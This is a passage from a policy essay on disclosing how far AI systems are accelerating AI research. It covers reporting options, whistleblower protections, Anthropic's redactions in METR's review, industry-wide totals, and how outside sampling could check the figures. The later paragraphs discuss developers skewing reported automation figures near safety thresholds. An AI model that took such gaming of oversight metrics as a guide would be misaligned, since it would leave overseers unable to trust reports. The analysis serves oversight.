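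In a report published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner and colleagues describe several options without choosing one. Companies could disclose key indicators to the government or the public, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. A two-tier system would give officials the detailed figures and the public a general summary. In the United States, companies could disclose through existing partnerships with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the government could compel private disclosure under the Defense Production Act. Better whistleblower protection would help in extreme cases, because most existing laws cover only illegal conduct, and a rapid acceleration may break no law. SB 53 already includes protections designed for employees of AI developers.

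Toner and colleagues warn that a strict duty to report could reduce what officials learn. Some workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally, and a legal requirement might make companies more guarded and give their lawyers more influence. A law could also fix a list of indicators that soon goes out of date. Officials can use informal requests and invited testimony instead, but a company can decline these when its answer would matter most.

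The companies' strongest objection is confidentiality. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious objection to disclosing methods, but it applies much less to a single percentage for internal inference, from which others could learn little about how to copy the research.

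METR's arrangement with Anthropic is one compromise. METR could not publish what Anthropic redacted, but it could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so the public gets a judgment from someone who saw the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a report like METR's has a 60% chance of appearing if research has sped up and a 6% chance if it hasn't. The report would raise an observer's probability of a speedup from 20% to 71%, far more than any hardware signal would, though someone who doubts METR's judgment should use a ratio lower than 10 to 1. Thezvi supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

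Chan and colleagues propose confidential reporting to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. If a total covered only two companies, each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Including five companies would limit each to learning the average of the other four, but the public would also learn only an average, which could hide one company's rapid acceleration.

Companies could also game the figures. A developer that wants investors has a reason to report more automation, while one close to a threshold in its own safety policy has a reason to report less. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That doesn't show that Anthropic skewed its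 estimate, but because the central estimate was just below two, small choices of method could decide which side of a limit it fell on.

Outside checks would make gaming harder at modest cost. For example, an evaluator could draw 400 random tasks from Anthropic's records and rate them independently. If Claude truly led 26% of tasks, the share in the sample would usually fall within about four percentage points of that. This would be precise enough to confirm a rise from under 1%, provided the evaluator sampled from all the records and not just those the company selected.
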